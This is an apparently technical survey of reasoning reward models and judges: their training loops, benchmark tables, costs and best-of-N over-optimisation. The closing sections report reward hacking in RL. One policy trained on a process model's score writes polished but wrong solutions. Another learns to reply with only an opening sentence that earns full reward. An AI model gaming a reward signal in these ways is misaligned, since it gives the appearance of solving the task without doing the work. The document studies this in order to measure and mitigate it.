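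The labels are evidently not unique to DeepSeek-V3.2. But the team had already discarded pairs on which the model's verdicts were inconsistent, so the remaining pairs were probably easier to judge. Agreement on which trace is more economical also doesn't show that economical traces should be rewarded.

Zhang and colleagues report that policies trained with the Thinking Reward Model reason better than those trained with the checker alone. This evidence is circular because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also made that comparison, using the same four questions. The accuracy results are more convincing because they depend on known answers.

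The judge might also favour the style of one model family, such as DeepSeek-Distill, which generated some of the training traces. This bias is unlikely to explain the best-of-16 gains, since all 16 candidates came from the same policy, but in reinforcement learning it could gradually shift a policy towards that style.

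## Judges trained to reason before they score

The Thinking Reward Model outputs only a number, although a language model reasoned at length to produce its training labels. In 2025, several groups instead trained the reward model to write its own reasoning trace before each verdict. The answers these judges read are usually finished solutions. Most of the training labels are ordinary preferences, so the judges are generative preference reward models, but their training data also contain many pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong.

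### The training loop

*RM-R1* and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) came out in the same month and use nearly the same loop.

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, one of which carries the label "preferred".
2. It writes an analysis and names a winner.
3. A program gives it a reward of +1 if the winner matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
4. The judge repeats this several times for each pair, and GRPO makes the analyses that ended in a matching verdict more likely.

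GRPO computes each analysis's advantage by subtracting the average reward for the pair from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight analyses pick the preferred answer, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The six each get an advantage of 0.58, and the other two each get −1.73. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs that it sometimes gets wrong. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the analysis.

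For mathematics and code, RM-R1's instructions tell the judge to solve the problem itself and then compare both answers with its own. Given the two attempts at 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, it would work out x = 11 and could reject the polished attempt without finding the bad expansion. For chat, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria instead.

The RM-R1 team first taught general Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 8,700 analyses by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of Claude's first attempts were wrong, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after it was shown the correct label. Reward Reasoning Models instead start from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and they need no example analyses. Their data pool contains about 420,000 pairs of answers, including 180,000 in which a program had checked that one answer was right and the other wrong.

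### Branch-and-Rethink

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that such judges spread their attention over too many criteria. Their Branch-and-Rethink model, which NVIDIA released in October 2025, works in two passes.

In the first pass, the judge picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as logical reasoning or computational precision, and notes specific problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads both answers with those notes and chooses the better one. For technical questions, its instructions rank correctness above method, and method above presentation. For the equation, it might choose computational precision, flag the line 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, and check that line in the second pass.

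The reward is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output that breaks the required format, and both passes receive the same reward. Since GRPO rescales rewards, 0 and −10 have the same effect as +1 and −1. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and go straight to a verdict, though the 14-billion-parameter model's average score fell only from 84.2 to 83.3.

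The training data combines HelpSteer3, the 80,000-pair Skywork set, and the 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 mathematics pairs that RM-R1 also used. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 pairs each, so it used at most 51,200 pairs.

The table compares it with three discriminative models and two earlier reasoning judges. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios. The last two columns are parts of RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%.

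| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 49.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 56.8 |
| RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek start) | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 91.8 | 74.1 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 91.9 | 75.0 |
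| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 94.1 | 77.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 |

The reasoning judges' advantage is almost entirely in mathematics and code. The discriminative models barely beat guessing on code, but INF-ORM still ranks first on the original RewardBench, where style reveals many of the answers.

These discriminative models are old, however, and Jiao and colleagues left out Skywork-Reward-V2, which had come out three months earlier. Its 8B version scores higher than the 14B Branch-and-Rethink model in both the normal condition of RM-Bench (95.0% to 88.1%) and the hard one (86.5% to 77.6%). A discriminative model can therefore do better on this test without writing out any reasoning, although Skywork AI needed 26 million preference pairs to train this one. A reasoning judge seems to need far fewer labels, but it uses more computation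 for every judgement.

The second pass adds only about one point to the average over the three tests. When Jiao and colleagues merged both passes into one instruction, the average fell from 84.2 to 83.3 for the 14B model and from 82.6 to 81.6 for the 8B model. A second pass without the chosen criteria scored worse than a single pass, and third and fourth passes also lowered scores. The single-pass 8B model almost matches the 32B Reward Reasoning Model, which averages 81.7. This is probably largely because the 8B model started from a newer model, Qwen3.

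### What the written analysis adds

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests whether the reasoning itself helps by including a control called DirectJudge, which uses the same starting models and training data but gives its verdict without any analysis first. These are scores on parts of the original RewardBench.

| Judge | Reasoning | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 79.5 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
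| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 90.0 | 70.4 | 80.7 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 90.9 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 98.3 | 81.1 | 90.7 |

Having the judges write an analysis before scoring added 7 to 11 points on reasoning. The effect was mixed on other tasks, and the larger judge did 4 points worse on difficult chat.

*RM-R1* reports a similar comparison on all three tests. A 32B judge trained only to name the winner averaged 77.4, and one trained on the same pairs to reason first averaged 81.2. Most of the difference came from RMB (65.9 to 73.0), with a smaller gain on RM-Bench (75.4 to 79.1). The answer-only judge also learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so the written analysis may not account for the whole gain.

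### Judge training or the starting model?

A judge that solves the problem first is limited by the quality of its solution, so the model it is trained from should matter a great deal. RM-R1 trained judges from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, many of them long reasoning traces. The table gives their accuracy on the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench.

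| Size | Mathematics, ordinary start | Mathematics, DeepSeek start | Code, ordinary start | Code, DeepSeek start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| 14B | 75.4 | 90.5 | 60.6 | 69.5 |
| 32B | 80.2 | 91.8 | 66.8 | 74.1 |

In mathematics, the better reasoner gains 12 to 17 points, and the 7B judge with the DeepSeek start beats the 32B judge without it. But the same 7B judge scores only 55.1 on RMB, against 66.4 for the 7B judge without that start, so skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to judging helpfulness.

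Results from the 7B Reward Reasoning Model support the same conclusion. Its training data excluded the program-checked pairs, and about 70% of it came from the Skywork set, which was also used to train the discriminative Skywork-Reward 27B. When choosing among 32 solutions to each MATH problem, the 7B judge reached 82.0% and the Skywork model 56.3%. The two learned from largely the same labels, so most of the gap must come from the starting model and the written analysis.

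Labelled mathematics pairs seem to matter less. When Jiao and colleagues removed all 10,000 from their training mix, RM-Bench scores fell by 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 14B model. Mathematics makes up a quarter of that score, so even if the whole loss came from mathematics, the mathematics score would have dropped by only about 1 to 4 points. The mix still included some mathematics from the Skywork set.

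Training improves a judge beyond what prompting alone achieves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested a DeepSeek-trained 32B model on RewardBench 2. It scored 61.5% with a prompt alone, 72.6% after RM-R1 training and 73.4% after Reward Reasoning Model training. The discriminative Skywork-Reward 8B (79.1%) and a prompted GPT-5 (83.4%) still scored higher.

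The 0.83 correlation between solving and judging in *Confidence as a Reward* is based on token probabilities, not written judgements. Each model read a solution, and the solution's score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the final answer. With only eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.97.

The method can also give a high score to a wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake. After the false line x − 2 = 5, a competent model will give the answer 7 a high probability. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked the right solution first on 27.1% of RewardMATH problems with this method, compared with 13.3% when it wrote out marks as a judge. A model evidently contains information about correctness that a simple grading prompt doesn't bring out. Judge training may work partly by teaching the model to use that information.

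### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that picks between two answers can be right by luck. Suppose its analysis settles a share s of the pairs correctly and it guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/2, and the share of its right verdicts that are lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / a

At 80% accuracy, a quarter of the right verdicts are luck, yet the training loop rewards them like any other.

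Wang and colleagues measured something close to this on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences. They counted a judge's criticism as flawed if its main points didn't match the annotators'. The criticism was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7B RM-R1 model's. These figures may be somewhat high, since a judge can raise a valid objection that the annotator didn't mention.

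They then added a bonus for criticism that matched the annotators', and used a second model to predict the bonus where no human explanation existed. Two 7B judges, one trained with the bonus and one without, each chose among eight answers by a DeepSeek-trained 7B policy. On MATH500, the policy's accuracy rose from 62.9% without a judge to 66.0% with the judge trained without the bonus and 67.6% with the one trained with it. On HumanEval+, the judge trained without the bonus lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 75.0%, while the other raised it to 86.0%. The drop is three or four of the 164 problems and could be noise, but the judge trained without the bonus did not help with code.

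### Choosing from the whole set at once

A reasoning judge can also read all the candidates together and name the best, instead of comparing them in pairs. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (February 2026). The model chooses among up to 16 candidates, so a guess is less likely to be right than in a pairwise comparison.

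The selector's training labels record correctness, so it is a reward model trained on reasoning traces. The team took 37,000 mathematics problems that the untrained model solved less than half the time, and had that model write 2 to 16 solutions for each selection task. In every set, at least one solution and at most half were correct. The selector received a reward for picking a correct one. The team also trained a separate selector on code, using unit tests to check the solutions.

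The table shows accuracy with eight candidates. HMMT is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | HMMT 2025, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 | 40.4 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – | 50.0 |
| 1.7B model, prompted | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 | 46.3 |
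| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| 8B model, prompted | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 |
| Oracle | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

A 1.7B policy generated the candidates for the first four columns. Training raised the selector's AIME 2024 result by 16 points compared with only prompting the same model, which is the clearest evidence here that judge training adds to the starting model's ability. In mathematics, training helped about as much as using a model five times the size. The gain on code was much smaller, and the selector trained on code reached at most 36.8%.

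On both AIME sets, the trained selector beats voting by about half a problem out of 30. It can see all eight answers, so it may often follow the most common one. On HMMT it beats voting by about three problems. When it chooses among the 8B policy's solutions, it comes within a fraction of a problem of the oracle, although the untrained selector solves only a quarter of these problems alone. A model can therefore pick out correct solutions that it would seldom find itself, so the ability to judge solutions is not tied entirely to the ability to solve problems.

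### What a judgement costs

RM-R1 and Branch-and-Rethink can write up to 8,192 tokens per judgement, while a discriminative model writes none. The RM-R1 team found that a 14B judge became more accurate as they raised this limit from 512 tokens to 8,192. Jiao and colleagues timed single judgements on two H100 processors.

| Reward model | Seconds per judgement | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
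| InternLM2-7B (discriminative) | 0.015 | 73.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B (discriminative) | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 7B (ordinary start) | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 32B (ordinary start) | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | 15.9 | 84.2 |

The 7B RM-R1 model takes 340 times as long as InternLM2-7B to reach the same average, so a small reasoning judge can be much slower without being any better. In reinforcement learning, a developer can avoid some of the delay by scoring one batch while the policy generates the next, but this doesn't reduce the computation.

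Judging in pairs multiplies the compute required. For N answers, a knockout tournament takes N − 1 judgements and comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, so eight answers need 7 judgements in a tournament and 28 in a full comparison. The tournament is usually enough. With the 32B Reward Reasoning Model, a tournament among eight MATH solutions reached 90.0%, and ratings based on pairwise comparisons reached 90.3%.

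A fair comparison with majority voting would spend the judge's tokens on more solutions. If one judgement takes r times as many tokens as one solution, then the same budget buys

votes = N + r × number of judgements

With r = 1, a tournament among eight solutions uses as much compute as a vote among 15. A selector that reads all eight at once uses as much as a vote among nine, plus the compute needed to read them. Toshniwal and colleagues gave voting only eight solutions.

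With more votes, majority voting converges on the policy's most common answer. Voting with equal compute should therefore do about as well as a judge when that answer is usually right, as on the two AIME sets, where the selector's small lead could be due to chance. Extra votes don't help when the most common answer is wrong. On HMMT, voting among the 1.7B policy's eight solutions did no better than a single attempt, although at least one of the eight had the right answer on 53% of the problems.

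## Over-optimisation when choosing the best of many answers

Most of the best-of-N results so far use between 8 and 64 candidates. A reward model that chooses well among 8 answers can still choose badly among 500, because a larger sample contains more unusual answers and the model scores some of them too high. Past some value of N, generating more candidates can make the chosen answers worse.

### How a rare error comes to win

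Suppose a policy attempts 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 many times. It gets x = 11 in 60% of its attempts, and in 39% it makes a mistake that the reward model recognises. In the other 1% it writes a polished solution that ends in x = 7, and the reward model scores this above every correct one. Best-of-N then succeeds if no sample is the polished one and at least one is right:

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.39^N

| N | 1 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
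|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.0 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 52.6 | 7.6 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 5, and by N = 64 it is lower than with a single attempt. But this reward model ranks a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 97.5% of the time, so a test on pairs would hardly reveal the problem. Accuracy usually falls less over a whole dataset. If only a tenth of the problems have such an error, they can lower overall accuracy by at most ten points.

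Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the same calculation in a general form. Let u again be the fraction of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at that position is right. Then

accuracy = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. In the example, Q is 0 up to u = 0.39, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 in the top 1%. As N grows, the weight shifts towards the top. At N = 64, 47% of the chosen answers come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall with N only if Q falls somewhere, so what matters at large N is how often the very highest-scoring answers are right.

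They also work out which kinds of scoring error cause a fall. With independent, normally distributed noise, as in the simple model by Gao and colleagues, quality never falls as N grows. If very large errors are a little more common (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off below the maximum. If they are much more common (a Student's t distribution), extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-N does no better than a random pick. It can do even worse if the reward model makes its largest errors on the worst answers. In simulations, some of these falls began only beyond N = 512, so quality that is still rising at the largest N tested may fall at a larger N.

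### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. Its scores counted as true quality. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and selected answers with the smaller models. The true quality of the selected answers followed

quality gain = d × (α − β × d)

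where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d at the start, before over-optimisation matters. The coefficient β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and is back to its starting level at twice that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 150. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, and doubles the gain there. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, a modest reduction in β can make over-optimisation irrelevant in practice.

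Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. More training comparisons gave higher true quality and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one, though its quality peaked at about the same divergence. The study used preference reward models and general instruction prompts, so the formula may not carry over exactly to accuracy on mathematics.

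Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model,

quality gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. For best-of-N, the limit stops rising once N is roughly as large as the number of relevant comparisons. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

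The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. The predicted shape still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B reward model. The prompts were a general mixture including mathematics and code. These were again preference reward models, and Aouad and colleagues didn't test whether correctness labels on reasoning traces would raise the limit faster.

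### RewardMATH and true accuracy

Mathematics allows a more direct test because a program can check the final answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* used MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small mathematics model, to write many solutions to each problem. Several published reward models then chose among them, and the paper tracked the accuracy of the chosen solutions as the number of candidates, N, grew.

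Some models with high scores on the original RewardBench, including Oasst-rm-2.1, collapsed early. Models with higher scores on RewardMATH, which compares one right solution with nine wrong ones, tended to collapse less. Among reward models trained for a separate experiment, those trained on smaller datasets peaked at lower divergences, as Gao and colleagues had found.

The 2025 follow-up put numbers on this. Kim and colleagues generated 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and had 14 published reward models choose among them. They fitted the formula by Gao and colleagues to each reward model's results, and defined a "degree of over-optimisation", γ:

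γ = area between the reward model's curve and the ideal curve / area under the ideal curve

The ideal curve is the one a perfect selector would produce. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as possible, and a γ of 1 means that its choices bring no improvement. γ is better described as the share of the possible gain that the reward model misses. Its name is a little misleading, because γ is also high for a reward model whose accuracy never falls but hardly rises.

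Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. They tried 16 designs on MATH500 problems. The table shows each test's r² for solutions by two policies, where r² is the share of the variation in γ among the reward models that the test accounts for.

| Test | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
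| RewardBench's own pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Right solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Wrong solution from a varied pool of models | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Both changes | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Both changes, three wrong solutions | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Both changes, nine wrong solutions | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten right solution, one GPT-4o mistake in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Removing only one of the stylistic clues helped little, but removing both made even a single comparison informative. The last row shows that having several wrong solutions isn't enough. Three wrong solutions from different models predicted γ well, while three versions of the same mistake, rewritten in different styles, barely predicted it. This fits the mechanism, since a large sample will contain many kinds of mistake and the reward model has to reject all of them.

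Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the target when designing a test. One design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of reinforcement learning, while the design that best predicted those results exceeded 0.83. They see this as another case of Goodhart's law and recommend γ as a check on a test's reliability. The warning is sensible, but the evidence is thin because the reinforcement-learning comparison included only nine or ten reward models for each policy. The strong link between γ and best-of-64 accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since both measure how well the same reward model chooses among the same policy's solutions.

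### Newer general models at large N

These reward models all came out in early 2025 or before. In *ROBON*, Geuter and Kornhardt (2025) used the general 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 to choose the best of N answers, with N up to 256. Accuracy on MATH500 and Minerva Math fell at large N, which they think was probably due to over-optimisation. Average accuracy over five datasets still rose slightly, from 56.0% at N = 64 to 56.3% at N = 256.

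The four policies were a mathematics specialist, two coding models and a general Llama model, yet at N = 16 their average accuracies all lay between 54.6% and 54.9%. Such different models would not normally perform so alike, so the experiment is weak evidence that the newer Skywork model over-optimises on mathematics.

Gui and colleagues found no clear fall in accuracy on mathematics. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH500 and GSM8K and tested four reward models on them. With the general 4B Skywork-Reward-V2, accuracy on MATH500 was highest at N = 256. With another general model, the 8B reward model from the Tulu 3 project, it peaked at N = 64 and then fell by half a point, well within the margin of error. When the Tulu model received only the answers, without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. But it didn't clearly fall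 when the researchers masked the question and kept the usual chat format, so the change of format may have caused much of the drop.

They found much worse results on code. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using published sets of 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scored answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With InternLM2-7B, accuracy fell by 17.1 points between N = 1 and N = 32. InternLM2-7B was the best general model on RewardMATH in 2024, but it had scored no better than guessing on the code part of RM-Bench. Accuracy also fell from the start with Starling-7B (by 16.5 points) and Nemotron-340B (by 7.6 points).

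These three judge answers poorly at every N, which an ordinary accuracy test can reveal. Only Eurus-RM-7B, a preference reward model whose training mix includes reasoning pairs, showed a clear rise and fall. It peaked at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. All 13 models score whole answers, and Gui and colleagues didn't test process reward models.

### Three remedies

An overrated answer may have a final result that few other answers share, so agreement between answers can serve as a check. Geuter and Kornhardt's method draws candidates from all four policies and adds them to a set one at a time. At each step it favours the candidate that adds most to a mixture of reward and agreement, and at the end the reward model picks from the set. Accuracy still fell on MATH500 and Minerva Math, but much less. The average over the five datasets reached 58.1% at N = 256, compared with 56.4% for the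 best single policy. Like majority voting, measuring agreement requires final answers that a program can compare.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network on the policy's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for others, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The corrected score is

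score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means assuming the worst where estimates are uncertain. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no correctness labels.

The experiment's main reward model was a general one from the Open Assistant project, which produced Oasst-rm-2.1. It chose the best of N answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N up to 512. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

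| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH500, peak | MATH500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from nearly 8 points to 1.5 and raised the peak. The small network had been trained only on GSM8K and helped less on the other two sets, where the best rule ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical answer. This reward model evidently contributed little on those tasks, so the results don't show how much pessimism would help a good one. Accuracy also rose and then fell on GSM8K with two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and Yu and colleagues report that both did worse than the Open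 Assistant model. One of the two, the 0.6B version, had scored 71.6% on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, so a model that is good at choosing among four answers apparently won't always be good at choosing among hundreds.

The third remedy is to draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each task in half. On one half, they check whether the highest-scored answers are right less often than the average answer. If so, they pick the N with the best accuracy on that half and use it as a cap on the other half. For the six failing combinations on code, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Choosing randomly among the answers, with higher-ranked ones more likely, raised it by the same amount. The check requires answers with known correctness, and it can't rule out a fall in accuracy beyond the largest N in the sample. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as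 good as the check at predicting where a cap would help, so a developer who already has that figure gains little from the check except a value for N.

### Process models with up to 128 answers

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained several reward models on Math-Shepherd's step-labelled solutions, all from the same 3B Qwen model. Their own "conditional" process model predicts, for each step, the probability h that the reasoning first goes wrong there. A solution's score is the probability that this never happens:

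score = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

where T is the number of steps. This resembles the later model by Gan and colleagues without the possibility of repair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the candidate solutions to the MATH500 problems.

| Reward model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary process | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
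| Conditional process | 53.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Conditional, no labels for the first error | 47.0 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| Oracle | 73.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 90.2 |

Accuracy levels off after N = 16 for the two process models with full labels. This is better than a decline, but the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose by 11 points between N = 16 and N = 128, and almost none of that gain led to higher accuracy with the reward models. The outcome model's accuracy fell 2.6 points from its peak, a difference of only 13 problems.

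The fourth row clearly shows over-optimisation in a trace-trained model. Without labels for the location of the first error, the conditional model learned only from whether each final answer was right, and it lost 8.8 points between N = 8 and N = 128. Labelling the first error in a tenth of the flawed solutions raised its accuracy at N = 128 from 38.2% to 47.6%. Outcome labels alone can't fully explain the drop, since the ordinary outcome model did much better as N grew. The conditional model probably did worse because a final-answer label constrains only the product of its step probabilities, so it can attribute an error to the wrong step.

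Step labels don't always prevent bad choices, either. Gan and colleagues used a process model trained only on part of PRM800K to choose among solutions from six policies. Averaged over N from 8 to 128, selection was more accurate than a single attempt for five of them. For the sixth, a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, selection lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%. Selecting with a model trained on final-answer labels instead gave 62.4%. PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first error, so the process model may have rejected long solutions in which an error was later corrected.

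### Both kinds on the same solutions

Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the only study here in which both kinds of reward model were run on the same samples. They tested nine preference models and five process models. The table shows the results for ten of these 14 when choosing among solutions written by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The last two columns give best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 and on questions from China's college entrance exam.

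| Reward model | Kind | γ | MATH500 | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 7B | process | 0.42 | 56.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | process | 0.46 | 52.8 | 22.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | general | 0.60 | 46.0 | 20.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | general | 0.66 | 41.6 | 18.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (v0.2) | general | 0.75 | 39.4 | 14.6 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | process | 0.76 | 37.4 | 13.8 |
| ReasonEval 7B | process | 0.77 | 37.0 | 13.1 |
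| ArmoRM 8B | general | 0.78 | 37.8 | 13.3 |
| Llemma 7B, trained on easier problems | process | 0.89 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1 1.4B | general | 0.99 | 26.2 | 8.2 |

The two best process models keep much more of the possible gain than any general model, and they also ranked first on solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other three process models do about as well as the middling general models or worse. Oasst-rm-2.1 brings practically no improvement on MATH500, however many solutions it chooses from.

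Training on reasoning traces may not be the main reason the two top process models lead. Both started from Qwen2.5 models, while the other three models started from older ones, so the starting model could account for much of the difference. The process models by Zhang, Shan and colleagues are another reason for caution. With the same MetaMATH policy but a separate set of samples, they reached 37 to 40% on MATH500 at N = 64, below InternLM2-7B's 46.0%. The general models in the comparison also date from 2024 or earlier. Testing Skywork-Reward-V2 and a current process model on one large set of solutions, ideally with both built on the same starting model, would be much more useful to a developer choosing today.

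## Over-optimisation when a model is trained on the reward

Best-of-N can only pick from answers the policy already writes, but training can make the policy write new kinds of text. If the reward model scores such text highly, the policy writes more of it, and after a few hundred updates it may write little else.

### Training on a process model's score alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured over-optimisation in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward was the score of a process reward model. They recorded the accuracy of the answers but didn't use it in training.

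| Reward model | Score for a whole solution | Reward during training | Accuracy on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 1.5B | score of the last step | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | lowest step score | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

On a set of 30 problems, 3 to 4% is about one problem. The two policies failed in different ways, largely because of how each score is put together.

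Skywork's model estimates at every step how likely the solution is to succeed, and Tiwari and colleagues used its estimate at the last step as the reward. The policy can therefore raise its reward by ending convincingly, and the earlier steps matter only as context for the ending. The policy learned to write elaborate, fluent solutions with faulty mathematics.

Qwen's model judges whether each step is correct, so the team took the lowest step score. With this rule, writing more can never raise the total:

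min(s(1), …, s(n), s(n+1)) ≤ min(s(1), …, s(n))

Suppose a correct solution to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 has two steps, scored 0.99 and 0.97, and an overall score of 0.97. A reply that only announces a solution contains no error and could score 1.0. GRPO would then make the empty reply more likely and the correct solution less likely. In practice, the policy ended up answering every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

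The same flaw does little harm in best-of-N, because an ordinary policy almost never stops after its opening sentence. A simple partial fix is to give zero reward to any reply without a final answer. This would stop a lone opening sentence from earning reward, but not the elaborate wrong solutions that Skywork's model rewarded.

### How much of the gain was style

The Skywork run doesn't show whether the policy's reasoning improved, because better reasoning on an AIME problem can still lead to a wrong answer. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues gave the policy problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on. They then had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics and scored both versions.

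| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. If the policy's higher scores had come from better mathematics, rewording should have made almost no difference.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content, but that share need not reflect better reasoning. Rewording keeps the number and order of the steps and everything else the policy included, so a solution that scored well for looking thorough would still look thorough. Because accuracy was near zero, 43% is better read as a rough lower estimate of the share of the gain unrelated to sound mathematics.

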